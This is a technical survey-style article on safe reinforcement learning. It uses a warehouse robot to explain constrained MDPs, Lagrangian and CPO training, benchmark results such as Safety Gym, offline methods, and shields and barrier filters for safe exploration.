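The substitute for the probability limit follows from Boole's inequality. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, the chance of having any is also at most 0.01. The reverse doesn't hold. A robot that gets stuck on the walkway for 50 steps in 1% of its episodes meets the 1% probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Designers who use the stricter substitute will never accept a policy that breaks the probability limit, but they may reject one that meets it. Wachi and colleagues report that most researchers rely on such approximations or on extra assumptions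 because the probability limit is hard to handle directly.

None of these results turns a limit on an average into a limit that holds every time. A policy that keeps its total cost under d in every episode also keeps the average under d, but the reverse isn't always true. D has an average cost of 0.5, but its cost is 1 in half of its episodes. The designer therefore has to choose between the two kinds of limit before training. Wachi and colleagues expect limits that hold every time to give more safety and usually less reward. They also consider limits at each step easier to work with than limits on totals, although the widely used open-source libraries mostly implement limits on totals.

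### The case for treating the two as one

Judging by some of these formulas, the two kinds of safety may be one kind in different notation. If designers can turn crossings into lost reward, avoiding bad outcomes is just good performance. Suppose the team subtracts f points from the robot's return for each episode with a crossing. A's expected return becomes 10 − f and D's becomes 12 − f/2, while B stays at 10 and C at 9. For any penalty above 4 points, B has the highest expected return, so it is the best choice, as it was under "never cross".

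This idea rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for this to be true. If a goal meets them, a designer can in principle express everything that matters in the reward and needs no separate limits.

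The reduction also works in the other direction, because a floor on the return is a constraint. If an episode has 100 steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, a designer can define the cost of a step as 1 minus its reward. Without discounting, the total cost is then 100 minus the return, so "a return of at least 9" becomes "a total cost of at most 91". Any algorithm that can handle a limit on total cost in every episode can handle this one.

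Exploration provides another argument for seeing a constraint as a part of the objective that the designers happened to write separately. An agent that maximises the return of the current episode already avoids crashes in that episode if crashes lower the reward. It acts recklessly because designers add exploration, such as random moves, to improve later episodes. Methods for safe exploration reduce the return lost to this exploration, so on this view, research on them mostly protects reward.

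This account fits the cliff walker well, which loses 100 points with each fall, but it doesn't fit the warehouse robot, which loses no points by crossing the walkway. Even if designers kept exploration from lowering the robot's return, the robot might still cross the walkway on every trip, as A does. The account covers the robot if the constraint counts as part of the objective, but that requires someone to have written the constraint down.

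### Why a limit is often easier to state than a price

The fine of 4 points was easy to find because the table listed all four policies, but a real team doesn't have that table before training. The threshold also depends on the other rewards. If the team doubles the reward for each crate, the fine has to exceed 8 points to have the same effect, while the rule "never cross" doesn't have to change.

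Ray and colleagues argue that designers cannot work out, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. They add that a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes a similar problem in robotics, where designers usually add up several reward terms with different weights, and finds no systematic procedure for setting the weights.

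OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, illustrates the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving remains profitable. With a constraint, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing the right fine, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

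Roy and colleagues, who work on characters for video games, measured how quickly guessing penalty sizes stops working as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also performed well. With two requirements, 2 of 49 agents complied and performed well. With all three, none of 343 did. A finer search or an expert's intuition might have found a combination that works, as they partly concede, but each attempt required another training run of 3 million steps.

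Limits can be hard to choose too. Roy and colleagues mention researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was normal. They instead use only costs of 0 or 1, so that the limit becomes the largest share of time the agent may spend on a given behavior. This limit is easy to understand, but it applies to an average, so an agent that stays off the lava 99% of the time can still step in it ten times in a thousand steps.

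### Where even the right price fails

A designer can know the right fine and still not get the right policy. Suppose the site manager allows crossings on up to a quarter of shifts. The team's best option is to toss a coin before each shift to choose between B and D. The robot then crosses on 25% of shifts and has an expected return of 11. An agent that maximises the fined return always runs D if the fine is below 4 points and always runs B if it is above 4. At exactly 4 points, B, D and every mixture of them score 10, so maximising the fined return doesn't single out the even mixture.

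*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a constrained problem can be solved by adding the right penalty to the reward. A standard problem with a single reward always has a best policy that never randomises, but under a constraint the best policy may have to randomise. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves this with a two-state example. It also notes that in applications such as driving, engineers may find random choices hard to justify to the people who hold them accountable. Yet if they insist on a policy that never randomises, even determining whether any such policy satisfies the constraints can be computationally intractable.

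*ReLOAD* notes an exception for limits close to the lowest or highest value that any policy can reach. "Never cross" is such a limit, which is why a large fine reproduced it easily.

Fixed reward weights can fail even on an ordinary patrol task. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The agent can meet the requirement by choosing between the two moves available at each step with equal probability, but no fixed weighting of the rewards for the three places guarantees that it will learn to do so. The paper's solution is to change the weights while the agent works. A region's weight rises when the agent spends too little time there, and the policy takes the current weights as part of its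 input.

Penalties also cannot express a preference for steady returns. C scores 9 and B scores 10 however large the penalty for crossing, so no penalty makes the team's agent choose C. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that the problem is general. Someone might reasonably prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot represent this kind of caution, because the agent receives the reward step by step, while the caution concerns the total return. They prove similar results for maximising one return once another has reached a threshold, and for instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did.

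These proofs require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the reward only has to rank one chosen policy highest, a suitable reward exists for any policy that is deterministic and doesn't change over time. But the designer would need to know that policy beforehand to write the reward, which would leave nothing to learn. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the policy people get depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

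The other half of the reduction, from returns to constraints, is mathematically sound. But a cost computed from the reward misses whatever the reward leaves out, so A satisfies "total cost at most 91" even though it crosses the walkway on every shift. Ray and colleagues therefore reject approaches that define safety only through a fixed reward, whether as steady improvement, low variance or a minimum return, because they "inappropriately conflate" the task with safety. This objection is too broad for a trading agent whose only danger is losing money, but it is correct for the warehouse.

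Ray and colleagues acknowledge that constraints can also fail, because a designer who forgets to penalise a harm in the reward may also forget to write a constraint for it. They prefer limits mainly because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further reductions make no useful difference. A robot that is quiet enough for the people around it gains little from being quieter, but an agent penalised for every decibel will keep giving up deliveries to reduce noise. Wear on a robot's joints has no such point. Every rough movement shortens the life of the part a little, and the repair bill shows how much that wear costs, so it belongs in the reward. The site rules already set the limit for the walkway.

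## Training a policy to keep average harm under a limit

A rule like "never cross the walkway" allows no violations, but a warehouse operator can tolerate a few scraped shelves a month. When some harm is tolerable, designers usually model the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the expected total cost, J_C(π), must stay at or below a limit d. They usually train the policy with the Lagrangian method, the most commonly used algorithm for constrained problems according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars.

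### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method puts a price on harm and changes the price during training. The price is a number λ (lambda), called the Lagrange multiplier. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its expected return and expected cost.
2. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, but use reward minus λ times cost in place of the reward.
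3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for an open-source library, gives the third step as a formula:

λ_new = max( 0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d) )

Here η (eta) is a step size, and the maximum keeps the penalty weight from going negative, because a negative weight would reward harm. Since only the reward changes, the method works with almost any learning algorithm. The library adds it to PPO and its older relative TRPO, among others.

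The method looks for the policy that maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) and the λ that minimises it. If a policy breaks the limit, increasing λ can lower its score indefinitely, so the solution must be a policy that respects the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that solving this version of the problem can in principle give the exact solution of the original. It adds that, in practice, updating λ automatically does not guarantee that the policy will respect the limit.

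### Two policies and a limit of 0.5

Suppose the warehouse robot can follow a fast policy, which has a return of 10 and scrapes 2 shelves per episode on average, or a slow one, which has a return of 6 and scrapes none. The limit is an average of 0.5 scrapes per episode. If the robot uses the fast policy in a share q of episodes, its expected return is 6 + 4q and its expected number of scrapes is 2q. To stay within the limit, q can be at most 0.25, so the best mixture has an expected return of 7.

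The matching multiplier is 2. With this multiplier, the fast policy scores 10 − 2 × 2 = 6, the same as the slow one. The multiplier is also the rate at which the average return rises with the limit. If the manager raised the limit from 0.5 to 0.6, the robot could use the fast policy in 30% of episodes and average a return of 7.2, which is 0.2 more return for 0.1 more scrapes.

The three steps find this value of λ without anyone having to calculate it. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.3, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ. At first the fast policy is best. Its cost is 1.5 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.45 a round and reaches 2.25 after five rounds. The slow policy is now best, and λ falls by 0.15 a round until it reaches 1.95. The fast policy is then best again, and λ rises to 2.40. From then on, training repeats a cycle of one fast round and three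 slow ones, with an average cost of exactly 0.5 and an average return of 7.

But designers who stop training and deploy the latest policy get only one of the two policies. With the fast one, average harm is four times the limit, and with the slow one, they give up a point of return. To get the mixture, they must keep both policies and pick one at random before each episode, or train a single policy that chooses its actions at random in the right proportions.

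Even the correct mixture runs the fast policy in one episode in four. Those episodes average two scrapes each, which the constraint allows. The return also varies, with 10 in some episodes and 6 in the rest.

Measured costs show the same pattern. On a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a Lagrangian version of TRPO had an average cost of 16.65 per episode during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the limit applies to each episode rather than to the average. It cut the average cost to 0.22, while task performance fell only slightly, from 2.91 to 2.81. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so the others must have averaged about 22 or more.

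### Constrained Policy Optimization

With the Lagrangian method, many of the policies produced during training can break the limit before the final one meets it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it.

At each update, CPO searches only among policies that act much like the current one. It uses the current policy's episodes to predict how each candidate would change return and cost, then picks the candidate with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The candidates have to be similar to the current policy because the predictions are reliable only if the robot keeps visiting roughly the same states. CPO also computes its multiplier from scratch at every update, so the penalty doesn't have to build up over several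 rounds of violations.

The theory limits how wrong the prediction can be. If the algorithm solves each update exactly, the new policy's expected cost satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest average difference allowed between the two policies. The number ε measures how much one action can matter. It is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, if the new policy chose one action and the old policy chose the rest. A bound of the same form limits how far the return can fall in one update.

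This guarantees only near-compliance, and the permitted excess can be large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of only 0.01 allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 14. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update which, starting from a policy within the limit, would never lower the return or break the limit. They don't use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

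The working algorithm loses some of the remaining guarantee because it treats return and cost as linear near the current policy and estimates both from a limited number of episodes. It then shrinks any update whose estimated cost is too high. If no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, it makes an update that only reduces cost. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that all this makes CPO more complex and slower to compute than standard methods.

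In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end, but with a four-legged robot the cost spiked at about round 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier that had been adequate while it could barely move became too low. Starting with a very high multiplier, 1,000, kept the simplest robot within the limit but could reduce its return substantially.

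### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years later, Achiam worked with Ray and colleagues on Safety Gym, a benchmark on which CPO did much worse. It combines three simulated robots (a simple one that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination comes in two constrained versions, one with a few dangers and one with many, which makes 18 environments. The dangers include forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Their layout changes every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

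Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 steps with an unsafe contact per episode, or 2.5%. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, shown as multiples of unconstrained PPO's results.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
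| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors and say the result contradicts the 2017 paper, although they left out the learned prediction that had served as CPO's safety margin. No constrained method taught Doggo to walk safely. PPO with a multiplier kept it near the limit but earned a return of 0.0.

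Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and trained each only three times per environment, so small differences in the table mean little. But the ranking held up in a later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), where Lagrangian methods were again the safest overall. CPO and its relatives earned high rewards but were less safe, particularly on complex robots.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor with more robots, tasks and algorithms. Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight of its tasks. They compared the ordinary multiplier update with a more responsive one, called PID, and with the best fixed multiplier from a search over 25 values. No method was best in every case, and changing only the limit could change which method did best.

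On a task where a robot drives to a series of goals, the ordinary update met a cost limit of 10, with a cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62. PID had a higher return, 22.34, but exceeded the limit with a cost of 27.47. When the limit was 25, all three methods exceeded it, with costs from 25.48 to 30.84.

These figures are averages over ten training runs, and Spoor and colleagues warn that a method that stays under the limit on average can still exceed it in single runs. Staying under the limit is also weak evidence of dependable performance. On a running task with a limit of 25, a fixed multiplier led to an average cost of 0.52, but the return averaged −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697. The ordinary update had a return of 3,387 and went slightly over the limit.

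Most methods still fail in harder layouts. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal through one, two or three rooms while keeping its average cost below 5. Many algorithms learned to do this in one room. Only the paper's own method, which predicts the states an agent will visit later, reached the goal safely more than 60% of the time with two rooms and more than 30% of the time with three. The other algorithms ran with default settings and the new one was tuned for the task, so the real gap is probably smaller.

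The multiplier is still widely used. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, and four of them are Lagrangian. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same idea to train robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input.

### Learning from a fixed record

A robot that learns from old logs doesn't scrape any shelves during training, but its designers can't run the current policy to measure its average harm, which is the first step of the Lagrangian procedure. They have to estimate the harm from episodes that other policies produced, and any error in the estimate directly affects the multiplier.

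*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this separate estimate. Its algorithm switches between five fixed multipliers from 0 to 5 and gradually shifts towards the ones that suit the problem. The proof that it approaches the best solution applies to a mixture of all the policies from training, like the mixture in the two-policy example. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the tested version keeps only the last policy, which the proof doesn't cover.

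The method was tested on DSRL, a standard collection of recorded data for safe offline learning, with a strict harm limit of 5 per episode. It was the only one of nine methods whose average harm stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. A method that only adds a Lagrange multiplier to an existing offline algorithm broke the limit on seven tasks, with harm between 7 and 30 times the limit. On the eighth, it stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward.

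The winning method also broke the limit in one of its three training runs on a drone task, even though its cost averaged 0.68 of the limit. The standard deviation was 1.18 times the limit, and because costs can't be negative, that run's cost must have been about twice the limit and the other two near zero.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, object to limits on average cost because such limits don't address violations in individual states. Their method uses recorded data to estimate whether any policy could avoid every future violation from a given state. Training aims for return in states where this seems possible and aims to reduce violations in the others. They report that the method met the cost limits on every DSRL task they tried. This is strong evidence about total cost, but it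 doesn't show that the robot avoids violations in every state where it could.

An average over tasks can also hide violations on individual tasks. *DexDICE* (2026) learns by imitating ten high-return episodes and ten safe ones, with the rest of the record as support. Its average cost was within the limit on each of three groups of tasks, but it broke the limit on 7 of the 38 individual tasks. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which filters the record before the agent learns from it, is more open about uncertain cases. When it can't certify the result, it falls back on a cautious selection and explicitly marks the result as uncertified.

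Comparing these results fairly requires knowing which policy each paper evaluated. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) points out that one earlier method was tested every 20,000 steps during training and only the best policy was reported. Selecting a policy this way requires a simulator, which offline learning is supposed to do without. The paper retrained the method and evaluated its final policy instead.

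### Oscillation and late compliance

The multiplier λ in the two-policy example never settled, and the same thing happens in real training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes this to the ordinary update, which adds up past violations. As a result, λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling quickly. By the time the agent complies, the penalty is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The penalty then shrinks for too long, and the violations return.

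The solution comes from control engineering. The multiplier λ depends on the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is rising, as well as on the running total of past violations. The penalty can therefore react at once and start to fall as soon as the violation shrinks. On a Safety Gym task where the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training, this method damped the swings and kept the cost near the limit.

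Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this update and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, it exceeded several limits that the ordinary update met, but they tried only one setting, with the term that responds to rising harm switched off. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says both updates still oscillate and proposes another controller, designed to counteract disturbances. It reports 74% fewer violations in the best case.

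A smoother multiplier doesn't guarantee compliance from the start. The proofs that Lagrangian methods work assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so Stooke and colleagues expect many violations before the penalty takes full effect. CPO can be slow too. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), CPO and a Lagrangian method each needed about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, to meet the limit on Safety Gym tasks. The paper's method, which learns a model of the environment and estimates that model's uncertainty, was the only one to stay within the limit throughout. A simpler method may be enough for a robot that trains in a simulator.

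### Choosing the limit

A limit can also be too high or too low. In the two-policy example, any limit of 2 or more has no effect because the fast policy already meets it, while a limit of 0 rules out the fast policy entirely. With real robots, nobody knows these thresholds beforehand, and Spoor and colleagues observe that people often pick an arbitrary number.

They suggest plotting the best return achievable at each cost limit. For a robot driving in a circle, return falls steeply if the limit goes below about 20, but raising it above 20 gains little. For a one-legged hopping robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, fairly flat from there to 300, and then steep again. They recommend testing algorithms at limits from different parts of the curve, such as 5, 200 and 400 for the hopper. Plotting the curves takes a lot of computation, since each one took 250 training runs.

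Such a curve shows how much a limit reduces the return, but a warehouse can't use it to decide how many scrapes are acceptable. That number has to come from the repair budget or the site rules. The curve is more useful for choosing a margin. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, since single runs often overshoot it. In the two-policy example, training for 0.4 scrapes instead of 0.5 would reduce the return from 7 to 6.8, a small loss for some protection against a bad run.

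### Harm that the cost misses

All of these methods limit only the harm that the cost signal measures. In Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching task, for example, the room contains a vase but there is no penalty for hitting it, so an agent could hit it in every episode and still have a cost of zero. The benchmark's total cost also counts a step inside a forbidden circle the same as a collision with a moving object, so an agent with a cost limit of 25 has no reason to prefer the less serious violation.

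Ray and colleagues propose addressing such gaps by learning the cost from people's judgements. They suggest testing this in Safety Gym, where comparing a learned cost with the built-in costs could show how much it gets wrong. A learned cost would cover breaking the vase only if the people judging the examples saw it break and minded.

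## Preventing unsafe actions while the agent is still learning

With most methods that limit average harm, the agent exceeds the limit many times before it learns to stay within it. A warehouse operator can accept this if a robot scrapes shelves, but not if it crushes a worker's foot. When even one violation is unacceptable, a safeguard must prevent violations from the start of training. Researchers call this problem safe exploration.

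### Why the agent needs outside knowledge

García and Fernández argue in their 2015 survey that an agent without outside knowledge cannot avoid every bad state. A robot, for example, has to hit a shelf to learn that doing so is bad. Generalising from experience may help a robot that has fallen down one stairwell recognise the next one, but it doesn't prevent the first fall.

Suppose two warehouses look identical to the robot, but a certain door leads to a corridor in one and to a flight of stairs in the other. The robot can stay safe in both by never driving through the door, but then it can't find out which building it is in. More generally, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) states that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment works.

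The missing knowledge can take several forms. Engineers may have a model that predicts where each action can lead, or a backup policy that is slow but safe. Human operators may have recorded demonstrations. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) start from behaviour that is robust but not very good and improve it gradually. They tested this approach on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. Engineers may also know a region where the robot is safe. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe methods that begin with a cautious region, often one a person has defined, and enlarge it as the agent gathers data.

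### Keeping a way back

One way to explore safely is to try new things only where retreat is possible. Hans and colleagues (2008) gave the agent a safety function, which estimates how dangerous a state is, and a backup policy, which can lead the system from a critical state back to a safe one. A warehouse robot that explores this way would proceed as follows:

1. It starts in a state it knows to be safe and considers an unfamiliar action.
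2. It takes the action only if the backup policy should be able to recover from the result.
3. If it reaches a critical state, the backup policy takes over and drives it back.
4. It records what happened, so that it can judge the next unfamiliar action better.

Hans and colleagues tested the approach on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, a machine that engineers usually know how to run cautiously.

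Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) required the agent to visit only states it can probably return from. They used a probability distribution over possible environments to calculate its chance of returning, instead of relying on a ready-made backup policy. One of their tests used Martian terrain, where a rover can drive into places it cannot leave. They proved that finding the best policy under this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their algorithm therefore searches a smaller set of policies that all meet the requirement, and may miss the best one.

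With either method, designers still have to mark collisions with people as unsafe separately, because the robot can drive back afterwards.

### Shields that check each action against a model

A shield checks actions before the robot takes them. Krasowski and colleagues describe the check that most such methods share. For each action in the current state, it asks:

1. Which states could the robot be in after this action, allowing for every error the model permits?
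2. Are all those states safe?
3. Does each of them still offer at least one action that passes this same check?

The third question matters because a robot can reach a point where it can no longer avoid breaking a rule, even though it hasn't broken one yet. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the walkway and heading straight for it, it is still on permitted floor but can't stop in time, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

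If the robot starts in a state where at least one action passes the check, it will have such an action at every step until the episode ends, because each approved action leads only to states with another approved action. The check may reject a harmless action, but it never approves a dangerous one, provided that the model covers everything the real robot can do.

Krasowski and colleagues credit Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) with one of the earliest shields of this kind. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, and a program turns it into an automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds. The program then combines the automaton with a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe in each state. During learning, the agent ranks several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks another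 action that is safe at random.

The preparation time grows exponentially with the number of states in the model, so this approach suits small problems with discrete states. Continuous problems are also hard to scale. One standard way to compute the largest safe region becomes impractical beyond four state variables, and a warehouse robot already needs four for its two position coordinates, heading and speed.

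A shield can also act before the agent chooses. Suppose a robot's policy turns left with probability 0.5, drives forward with probability 0.3 and turns right with probability 0.2, and driving forward is unsafe. The shield sets the forward probability to zero and scales up the other two, so the robot turns left about 71% of the time and right about 29%. Krasowski and colleagues call this action masking. Masking is easy to implement when there are few actions, because the shield can check them one by one.

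### Filters that choose the nearest safe action

Speed and steering angle vary continuously, so a shield can't check every possible value. A filter can instead replace an unsafe action with the safe action closest to it. If the policy requests 1.5 metres per second and the highest safe speed is 1.0, the robot drives at 1.0. Written as a formula, the filter executes

a_safe = the action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖, among all a′ that are safe in state s

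where a is the action the policy requested and ‖a′ − a‖ is the size of the correction. If a is already safe, the correction is zero.

A barrier function is one way to define which actions are safe. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

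For a robot that can change speed instantly, h can be its distance from the walkway. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.5 when it is 1 metre away, and 0.1 when it is 20 centimetres away, so it never reaches the walkway. A real robot needs time to brake, so its barrier function must also include the braking distance. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a suitable function is not trivial, especially when obstacles move.

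A Lyapunov function L, the energy-like quantity from control theory, is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. To prove that the system settles down, it must satisfy

L(next state) < L(current state)

in every state except the resting one. This also gives a safety guarantee if every unsafe state has a value of L above some level and the system starts below that level, because L can never climb back up to it. The condition is stricter than a barrier function's, since it forces the system to keep moving towards rest, so a barrier function suits a delivery robot's route better. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, mention an influential Lyapunov method for learning agents from 2017 and point out that it relied on people resetting the system by hand at every time step.

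Filters can also plan ahead using model predictive control, which searches for a sequence of actions that starts close to the requested action, stays within limits and ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If the search fails at some step, the robot follows the rest of the last successful plan.

### What the mechanisms need and how they compare

| Mechanism | What the designers must supply | What it guarantees if that is correct |
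|---|---|---|
| Backup policy | An estimate of danger and a policy that leads back to safety | The agent stays where the backup policy can rescue it |
| Return to the start | A probability distribution over possible environments | The agent can get back with a chosen probability |
| Shield | A model of where each action can lead, usually with few states | The agent never takes an action that the model shows to be unsafe |
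| Nearest-action filter | A model with bounded errors, and a barrier function or a safe region to end in | The system never leaves the safe region |

None of these guarantees says anything about the return.

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of correcting actions: masking, choosing the nearest safe action, and replacing an unsafe action with an unrelated safe one, such as a random one. They tested these on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same safe region, so differences in performance came from the correction itself. They trained five versions of standard learning algorithms, ten times each.

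The unprotected agents still broke the safety limits after their returns had levelled off, while the protected agents never did. On the drone, replacement gave the highest average return of the three methods and intervened least often. The nearest-action filter was harder to use because small rounding errors sometimes left it without a solution. It also tended to put the drone at the edge of the safe region, leaving few safe actions for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the filter mainly to teams that already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

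These are small problems with known equations, and few studies in this literature use real hardware. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies with hard guarantees and marked only a handful as including physical experiments.

### Building a shield from samples

Engineers often don't know exactly how likely a wheel is to slip. They can estimate the probability from samples, but a shield based on that estimate may be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield built from a range for each probability instead of a single value.

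If an action never led to a fall in 10 samples, a standard 95% confidence interval still allows a fall probability of up to 31%. After 100 samples the upper limit is 3.6%, and after 20,000 it is about 0.02%. The limit never reaches zero, so no number of samples can prove that a fall is impossible.

The shield gives each episode a budget, which is the highest probability of a violation that it allows. Suppose the budget is 5%. One action has an estimated 10% chance of taking the robot to a wet part of the floor, and otherwise takes it to a dry part. The agent plans to accept a 30% risk of a later violation if the robot reaches the wet part and a 2% risk if it reaches the dry part. The total risk is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%, so a shield that treats the 10% estimate as exact allows the plan.

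If the samples only show that the probability of reaching the wet floor is between 5% and 15%, the worst-case risk is 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 2% = 6.2%, so the robust shield rejects this plan. It would allow the same action if driving more carefully on the wet floor cut the risk there to 22%, because the worst-case risk would then be exactly 5%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions of each of three small simulated problems: streaming media, crossing a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state and set an overall confidence level of 95%. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the threshold wherever they could be built. In one version of Pacman, the ranges from small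 samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measured rates. But the proof depends on samples of every relevant action in every state, including dangerous ones. The experiments drew these samples from a simulator that matched the true environment. A team without a simulator would have to find them in old logs, as methods that build shields from fixed data do. Otherwise, it would have to collect them in the real environment by taking the dangerous actions the shield was supposed to prevent.

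### Exploring from a policy that already works

A company that already has a safe but slow policy can use it as the starting point. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act for as long as the old one could still finish the episode within the cost limit. At each step it does the following:

1. Add up the cost so far in this episode.
2. Predict the future cost if the robot takes the new policy's action and then hands control to the old policy. The prediction includes a surcharge where the model is uncertain.
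3. If the total is below the limit, take the new policy's action. Otherwise, let the old policy choose.

If the limit on total cost is 10 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 4 so far, the algorithm allows an action with a predicted future cost of 5 but not one with a predicted future cost of 7.

The new policy learns inside a model of the environment, where the simulated episode ends as soon as the old policy would have to step in. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the old policy would have earned from that point. This gives the agent an incentive to find behavior that stays within the limit without help, but only if that behavior earns more than the old policy would.

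Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER stayed within the safety limits throughout learning on five simulated tasks where the old policy came from an inaccurate simulator. They also tested learning directly on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, SOOPER stayed within the limit and ended with about twice the old policy's reward.

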